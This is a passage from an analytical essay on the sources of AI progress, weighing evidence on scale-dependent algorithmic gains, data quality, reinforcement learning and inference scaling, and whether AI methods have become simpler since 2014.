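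If this is right, much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms came from running a few inventions at larger and larger scales. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are all built the same way and trained with more compute each year. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

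### How far to trust the reconstruction

The weakness of this work is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1e17 FLOP by the usual formula. The reconstruction applies the resulting slopes at a compute budget more than 100,000 times larger. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale to check whether the slopes still hold.

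Small errors in the slopes therefore change the estimate a lot. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they held the loss at 1e16 FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is too pessimistic because most of it comes from curves that no longer pass through the measured points. In each case, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain.

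The LSTM's slope could also be too shallow for reasons unrelated to its design. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The total is also unsettled, since earlier versions of the paper gave different figures. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* relies on one of those versions and gives 21,400 for the gain by 2025.

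The reconstruction may also understate the role of scale. It uses a fixed gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers, but Forethought cites two studies in which this gain keeps rising with compute. The estimates are 7 at 1e22 FLOP from one study and 20 at 1e20 FLOP from the other. They disagree, but both are well above 2.

I would put more weight on the direction than on the size.

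An earlier study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, so the evidence isn't limited to one set of small experiments.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) instead attributes most of the progress to data. He argues that forecasters wrongly credit algorithms with all the progress that compute doesn't explain. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which is much stronger than Meta's Llama 2 even though he considers their design and training set-up practically identical. He thinks the difference comes almost entirely from the training text. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic data (text that other models generate), much of it mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He adds that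 Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge admits he has little hard evidence. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, ran a small version of this test. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each stage from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 1e19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of test questions, because loss on one text would favor whichever dataset resembled it.

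Newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave 3.7. This supports Millidge, at least for small models and public data. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the roughly 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

Data's advantage may be smaller at larger scales. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from training only on the most useful text, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to go through many times. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best.

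Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model design mattered little. Many design changes were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down. These changes save no compute in a small experiment, but without them developers could not have used the larger amounts of compute.

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues compared losses on a single dataset, so they could not detect a benefit from training on better text. In the published comparisons they rely on, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Patel and Han measured test scores, which depend much more on whether the training text resembles the questions. The choice of training data can therefore have a large effect on test scores even when it has little effect on loss on ordinary web text.

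Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, also makes the contribution of better methods harder to measure. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. The apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, but it is less clear that it helps developers reach a new one.

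Andrej Karpathy's small open model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. These are plausible but rough guesses, chosen to fit the total. If they are right, better data was the largest factor but explains less than a third of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

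### How fast methods improve each year

Estimates drawn from past models have another problem, because developers don't choose their compute and data at random. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that Ho and colleagues assume all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality some have better methods than others, which may affect how much data they use.

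The bias can make the estimated improvement from better methods too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate is too low because the statistical model attributes some of the methods' effect to data. The estimate is too high if good methods let a developer use less data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45 percent a year and got estimates of 16.5 percent and 93 percent, respectively, though the exact numbers depend on his assumptions.

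Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated. Controlled experiments give an exponent for data of about 0.37, while their fit gives about 0.04. If extra data appears to reduce the error very little, then a year of better methods looks equivalent to an enormous increase in data. The ratio of the two exponents suggests that the growth rate could be about nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, this would reduce the gain from 22,000 to:

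22,000^(1/9) ≈ 3

That is implausibly low, since Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a gain of 7.9 in very small models. Whitfill calls his figure a first pass, and the exponents may also differ because the preferred formula of Ho and colleagues has no floor. Leaving out the floor generally produces much smaller exponents, but it should also shrink the estimated effect of better methods, so it need not distort the ratio between the two. Whitfill's criticism shows that the estimate could be far off but doesn't establish the size of the error.

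Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It then used the scale to estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same ability. Epoch AI's newsletter lists the results alongside two other estimates from 2025, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The ranges in the table show the reported uncertainty.

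| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Scores on easy tests, small models, public recipes and data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Loss, reconstructed from known methods as compute grows |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Loss on standard texts, pretraining only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 (2 to 40) | Ability, mostly from pretraining |
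| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 (2 to 50), or 10 to 20 by other methods | Ability across many benchmarks |
| Scher | 16 (best guess 20, from 2 to 200) | Compute needed for fixed levels of ability |

The higher figures come from studies of benchmark scores, which reflect gains from better-targeted data, distillation and some post-training. Loss on standard texts captures little of these gains. Some of the difference may also arise because developers trained models to do well on the benchmarks, and those models improved less at other things.

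Small differences in the yearly rate lead to very different total gains over time. Over six years, a rate of 1.57 gives a gain of about 15-fold, a rate of 3 gives about 730-fold, and a rate of 10 gives a million-fold. Anson Ho, who worked on two of the studies in the table, guesses in Epoch AI's newsletter that the current rate is about 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. But he finds it hard to see how GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart and fairly similar in design, could differ a million-fold in efficiency. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements both contribute, but isn't sure they are enough to explain a difference that large.

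This uncertainty also affects the finding that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were wrong mainly about methods, because the finding assumes a rate of 3.0 a year. Methods would account for less of the forecasts' error at a rate of 2 a year and more at a rate of 6.

### Whether compute and data were enough

Taken literally, the claim that compute and data alone produced the results is false for the whole period since 2012. A forecaster who knew how much compute developers would use in 2023, but expected them to keep using LSTMs, would have predicted too high an error. When extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, the LSTM curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted gives an error of about 1.31 above the floor, while their transformer curve gives about 0.76. The difference is much larger than the usual error of a scaling law, and the forecaster could not have corrected the prediction from the amounts of compute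 and data.

The claim fits loss after 2018 much better. To predict it, someone who already knew the transformer's curve would have needed to add only the Chinchilla correction, mixture-of-experts designs and a small gain from other changes. The claim fits test scores from the same years less well, because the kind of data changed too, and a token count measures only the amount.

How much credit compute deserves for the whole period depends on what we do with a method that pays off only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme formula:

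capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and quality helps only up to the level of compute available, so that capability is T multiplied by A or T, whichever is smaller. If A stays at 1,000 while T grows from 1 to 10 to 100, capability grows from 1 to 100 to 10,000. A researcher who assumes that capability is A times T will divide by T and conclude that the algorithms improved from 1 to 10 to 100, although they did not change.

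*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to the eight-month halving time because, if developers adopt the transformer once and then only scale it up, its growing advantage over the LSTM will look like a series of new inventions. On that view, the later gains should be credited to compute. But those gains also depended on the invention of the transformer, since the same compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs. In the 9-point example, this is the dispute over the 4 points that need both the method and the compute.

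Step 4 concerns what a person could have predicted, which depends on when they made the forecast, so we don't need to settle that dispute. Before 2017, the transformer's slope was unknown, so knowing how much compute would grow would not have been enough to predict the progress. Even someone who tried the transformer at a very small scale would have seen only a modest advantage. Once researchers had measured its slope, most of the later fall in loss followed from scaling it up.

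## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and probably used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, and the top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index kept rising. Someone who knew only how much compute was used to train each model would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker.

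Larger pretraining runs seem to have kept working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its scores were on or above that trend. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of better methods, which should have put it well above the trend.

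Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold estimate is rough because the data are limited and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

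OpenAI could have used the same techniques on GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments. Competitors were also catching up. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. But scaling laws relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, so the final run's compute is the right figure for testing premise 2.

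### Training a model to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. To train one, developers take a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. They then repeat four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
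2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give the formula for the third step in a widely used method called GRPO:

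advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. A language model that started with random parameters would almost never produce a right answer to reinforce. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, contrast this reliance on pretraining with AlphaZero, which learned from self-play alone.

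The model also has to generate a lot of text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 512 problems at every training step. Over 200 steps, that comes to about 1.6 million solutions, each up to 16,384 tokens long.

### Longer answers and repeated attempts

Using more compute at inference can also improve a model's answers. Writing ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much compute, and the model can use the extra tokens to work through intermediate results, check them and try another approach if the first one fails.

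Another option is to have the model attempt the problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that is right 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of giving at least one right answer in 16 attempts. This helps only if there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as running tests on software. For other problems, a developer can take the most common answer, which works if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make the developer more likely to choose the wrong one.

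### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. One showed accuracy rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute spent on answering. Both graphs plotted compute on a logarithmic axis spanning a factor of about 100.

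In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that the increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase. A later OpenAI graph, covering both o1 and its successor o3, showed accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is also about 16 points per tenfold increase.

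*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok 4.

Much of the benefit of this training comes from longer answers. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the model it was probably based on. The reasoning model was only somewhat better when answers were the same length, but it could also make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which produced a much larger gain.

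### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public study of how these gains grow with compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems it solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the share of problems solved after training with compute C.
- R₀ is the share solved at the start.
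- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1.

| GPU-hours | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,111 | 24% |
| 3,333 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 30,000 | 50% |
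| 90,000 | 56% |
| 270,000 | 59% |

Each row has three times the compute of the one before. The gains are 6, 10, 10, 6 and 3 points, so the middle of the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis. Ord thinks OpenAI's straight lines are probably the middle part of such a curve. If so, they don't show how close the ceiling is.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results when they continued to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they successfully extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These are two- to threefold increases in compute, while developers have predicted pretraining loss over increases of hundreds or thousands of times. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

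The ceiling depended on the recipe. In one experiment, calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers and larger batches of problems slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings. Many other details mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. A forecaster who knew how much compute was used but not these details could therefore have been wrong about the final score.

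Tan and colleagues used a different formula. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems and found that the share of problems a model got wrong fell as a power law in compute. Larger models learned more efficiently, but this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. Training on the same problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but training on them 100 times led to overfitting. The gains carried over to other maths tests but hardly at all to code or science, and larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles.

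Shen and colleagues studied chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters.

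Meta has also published curves for Muse Spark, a commercial model it released in April 2026. Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the model improved steadily on problems it had not trained on.

| Study | Models | Range tested | Fitted curve | Does it level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, plus a larger model | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours | S-shaped | Yes, at a level that depends on the recipe |
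| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 72-billion model predicted from smaller ones | Power law | The formula has no ceiling below a perfect score |
| Shen and colleagues | Chess models, 5 million to 1 billion parameters | 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning | Straight line against log compute | Most runs were too short to tell |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Fitted to 200 steps, extended to 350 | S-shaped and straight line | One run did, the other did not |
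| Meta | Muse Spark | Compute not given | Straight line against log steps | No sign of it in the published curve |

In the two runs by Cheng and colleagues, the straight line and the S-shaped curve fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. But with nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

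### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. One way to investigate is to compare pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@1024, the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a pretrained model solves each of them 5 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@1024 is almost 100 percent. After reinforcement learning, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 50 percent, which makes it ten times more reliable on a single attempt, but its pass@1024 falls to 50 percent because it can no longer solve the second problem.

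Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had before them, but they also found exceptions. On a planning task called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised a Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. On a set of programming problems, pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the training included code.

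When the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after, the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions used an approach that did not appear in any of the 16 earlier solutions to the same question. In one programming problem, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of its 16 solutions.

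That doesn't prove that the model learned a new approach. If it had already used an approach 4 percent of the time, 16 samples would miss it about half the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@1024 without creating any new ones. Shen and colleagues similarly found that on hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but also reinforced some wrong moves.

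The evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what pretraining made possible, though it can't rule out new abilities. In practice, the difference may not matter much. A solution that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless something can recognise it, so a model that learns to find it every time has gained an ability in the ordinary sense. The chess result matters more for step 4, because if pretraining loss predicts how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, some of the later gains are predictable from compute and data, but only for someone who has already measured how this training works.

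### Ord's one-time scale-up

Ord argues that developers have already made most of the affordable gains from reinforcement learning. From OpenAI's graphs, he infers that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Two earlier studies, one of board games and one of several kinds of AI system, suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Combining these results, Ord estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

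Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of it. The table is based on Ord's illustrative figures, with pretraining compute set at 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
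| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total, while the last multiplies it by nine. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by hundreds of thousands, which nobody could afford. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which developers would depend mainly on inference compute. Developers pay for inference compute every time someone uses the model, so he thinks the cost of further progress will shift from training to use.

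In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a reply that appears to be Ord's puts the limit slightly later, suggesting that reinforcement learning compute could grow about tenfold before it matches pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

The estimate rests on very little data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs without absolute numbers. Better methods could also change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as the standard GRPO method. If the same were true of o1, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, rather than a 10,000-fold one, would be enough to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. But that comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the same gain may not apply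 to them.

Ord's point that each tenfold increase costs more than the last holds for any method that starts as a small part of the budget, whatever the exact slope. The slope, which nobody outside the companies knows, determines how much developers can gain before further increases become too expensive.

### The cost of longer answers

Epoch AI also doubts that longer answers will stay expensive. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly five to tenfold a year. It warns that the real fall may be smaller, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do unusually well on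 benchmarks.

These falling prices apply to abilities that already exist. The best model at any time may still be expensive to run on the hardest tasks it can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examines whether the growth in task length that METR measures depends on rising costs, and finds moderate evidence that the hourly cost is increasing.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the cost of using AI for a task with the cost of paying a person to do it. The ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise across successive leading models. Even with spending on AI limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

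Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why the ratio matters. Suppose a model uses $2 of compute on a task that takes a person one hour and $20 on one that takes ten hours. The longer task costs more because there is more work to do, and this doesn't make AI less competitive with human labour. If the model needs $20 of compute to succeed at the one-hour task, AI does become less competitive.

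Redwood Research's result is evidence against the idea that rising spending explains the recent trend in time horizons. It is consistent with Ord's finding that the first reasoning models gained mostly from longer answers, because an answer can become 30 times more expensive and still cost far less than a person would charge.

### More compute or a new method

Reasoning models used more compute than their predecessors, but the increase is too small to explain their progress. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added only 3.75 percent to its training compute. If DeepSeek had used that compute for more pretraining, the Chinchilla curve implies that the error above the floor would have fallen by about 0.6 percent. The choice to use it for reinforcement learning made far more difference than the amount.

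A forecaster in early 2024 would therefore have underestimated the models of 2025, even knowing how much training compute they would use. For GPT-5, the forecaster would probably have predicted a decline instead of an improvement. In the terms used for pretraining efficiency, the new techniques provided a large compute-equivalent gain, so these results count against step 4 if it is read as a claim about training compute and data alone.

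The claim is more plausible if it includes inference compute. AlphaGo, once trained, played much better when it used more hardware during a game, and the board-game study that Ord cites measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in 2021. An informed forecaster could have guessed that language models would also benefit from more time to answer. But earlier models made poor use of long chains of reasoning, and changing that took reinforcement learning. Its basic methods dated from the 1990s, yet no public curve showed how well they would work on large language models.

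Since o1, people who follow the published curves have had less reason to be surprised by further gains in mathematics and coding. These curves support a version of premise 2 for the new methods, though only over small increases in compute and mostly on problems similar to those used in training. The claim would be impossible to test if it were extended to each new use of compute only after that use had succeeded.

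Testing it properly requires figures that the largest developers keep secret. OpenAI left the absolute amounts of compute off its o1 graphs, and Meta gives training steps instead of compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but there seems to be no public figure for GPT-6 Astra. Ord's forecast is just as hard to check. The Capabilities Index has kept rising since GPT-5, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers.

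Even with full disclosure, researchers would have to agree on what to count. Epoch AI points out that, as with distillation, it is unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

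## Whether the methods have become simpler

Premise 3 is that AI's methods did not become more sophisticated and in some ways became simpler. People who argue about it often mean different things by "simpler":

- fewer hand-designed parts for each task
- fewer different architectures across tasks
- a shorter description of the core algorithm
- less theory needed to understand the system
- less engineering in total

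A change can make a system simpler in one of these ways and more complicated in another. In 2016, Google began replacing the software behind Google Translate with a neural network. The Google engineer Jeff Dean later reported that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000. But those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, Google's general library for neural networks, which is itself a very large program. The description of the translation method became much shorter, but much of the engineering moved into the library.

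### A translation system of 2014

In 2014, Google Translate and most of its rivals translated phrase by phrase. Engineers built several models separately and combined their scores. To translate "black cat" into French, one model supplied "noir" and "chat" as likely equivalents, another scored whether to swap them, and a third scored "chat noir" higher because that order is more common in French. A transformer trained to predict text has no separate model for any of these jobs.

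| Job | Phrase-based system, about 2014 | Transformer trained to predict text |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into units | Rules for each language | One list of word pieces, compiled automatically |
| Matching words across languages | Alignment model trained on translated sentences | No separate part |
| Proposing translations | Large table of phrase pairs | No separate part |
| Changing the word order | Reordering model, sometimes with handwritten rules | No separate part |
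| Making the result fluent | Language model based on counts of short word sequences | The same network |
| Balancing these models | Separate tuning step | No separate part |
| Producing the sentence | Search program that combines all the scores | The network picks one token at a time |

Speech recognition systems of the period also chained several parts together. They measured the strength of different frequencies about a hundred times a second, on a scale designed to imitate human hearing. One model estimated which speech sound each slice of audio contained, a pronunciation dictionary turned the sounds into possible words, and a language model chose among the words. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) replaced most of this with one transformer that transcribes speech in dozens of languages, though its input is still hand-designed frequency measurements.

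These are the strongest examples of simplification, but the trend began before the transformer. The LSTM translation system of September 2014 already used a single trained network instead of the chain. Five such networks, with their predictions averaged, scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, slightly above a phrase-based system's 33.3. The network translated much better when given the English words in reverse order, a trick that transformers don't need.

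### What DeepMind removed from AlphaGo

The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in 2016 learned from about 160,000 games between people. DeepMind gave it 48 layers of information about each position, including whether a ladder (a forced chase across the board) would succeed. One network proposed moves and another estimated who was winning. A much faster, cruder program also played promising positions to the end of the game, and AlphaGo averaged those results with the second network's estimate.

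DeepMind removed most of this in two steps, with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and AlphaZero two months later.

| Part of the system | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games to learn from | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-designed information about Go positions | Yes | No | No |
| Separate networks for moves and for who is winning | Yes | No | No |
| Fast program that plays positions out | Yes | No | No |
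| Rotated and reflected copies of positions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test matches to decide which version generates the next games | No | Yes | No |
| Search through possible moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules of the game supplied by people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The same method also learned chess and shogi with nearly the same settings.

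Some changes added components. AlphaGo Zero also adopted residual connections, developed for image recognition in 2015, which add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks easier to train. DeepMind estimated that they were worth about 600 Elo points, roughly as much as merging the two networks. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero also removed the need for the rules during search by adding a network that learned to predict the consequences of each move. This reduced what people had to supply but made the core algorithm longer to describe.

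Two explanations fit this history. Each new insight in AI may replace several hand-built parts of earlier systems, in which case the simplification should continue. Or a new technique may have just become practical, and researchers tried its simplest uses first. In that case, later progress should look more like ordinary software development, in which engineers add subsystems and handle special cases. We can't tell from Go which explanation is right, because a program can generate unlimited Go games with certain results, and language has no comparable source of perfect data.

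### LeCun's network, 33 years later

Image recognition is different because its networks were already fairly simple in 2014. Karpathy's *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* says that LeCun would have found AlexNet's architecture and training algorithm extremely recognizable in 1989.

To test how much had changed, Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. It had 9,760 parameters and learned to read handwritten digits from 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop in 2022, nearly 3,000 times faster. The original images seem to be lost, so he made a similar set from a later collection. He then added modern techniques one after another and, separately, more data.

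| Version | Training images | Test error | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.0% | 102 |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 7,291 | 4.1% | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 7,291 | 4.4% | 87 |
| And a modern optimizer | 7,291 | 3.6% | 72 |
| And copies of the images shifted by a pixel | 7,291 | 2.2% | 43 |
| And dropout with a simpler activation function | 7,291 | 1.6% | 32 |
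| Reproduction with more data only | 50,000 | 2.7% | 54 |
| All the changes and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% | 24 |

Dropout switches off random units during training so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Together, the modern techniques cut mistakes from 82 to 32, or by about 60 percent. They also made training take almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989.

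More data alone prevented 28 mistakes and the techniques alone prevented 50, but together they prevented only 58. Their effects overlap because shifted images, dropout and extra data all reduce overfitting.

Some of Karpathy's changes simplified the method. He replaced one activation function with a more basic one, and his first reproduction used plain gradient descent instead of the version of Newton's method the 1989 team used. Dropout, shifted images and the modern optimizer made the method more complicated. Overall, it stayed about as complicated as before. The network still consisted of layers, and training still adjusted the parameters a little at a time to reduce the error.

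Karpathy also tried a tiny transformer of about the same size, and it did worse than LeCun's design. He points out that residual connections and methods for rescaling a network's internal values become useful only in much larger networks, mostly because they keep training stable. Larger networks therefore needed new parts, which complicates the idea that developers scaled up simple methods.

### Whether 2014 is a fair starting point

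Neural networks began to replace systems made of many separate parts in translation and speech around 2014, so a comparison that starts in that year shows a large simplification. In image labelling, most of the simplification had already happened by then. AlexNet had replaced systems that extracted hand-designed features and passed them to a separate classifier, and VGG, one of the best networks of 2014, was mostly a stack of small filters of the same size.

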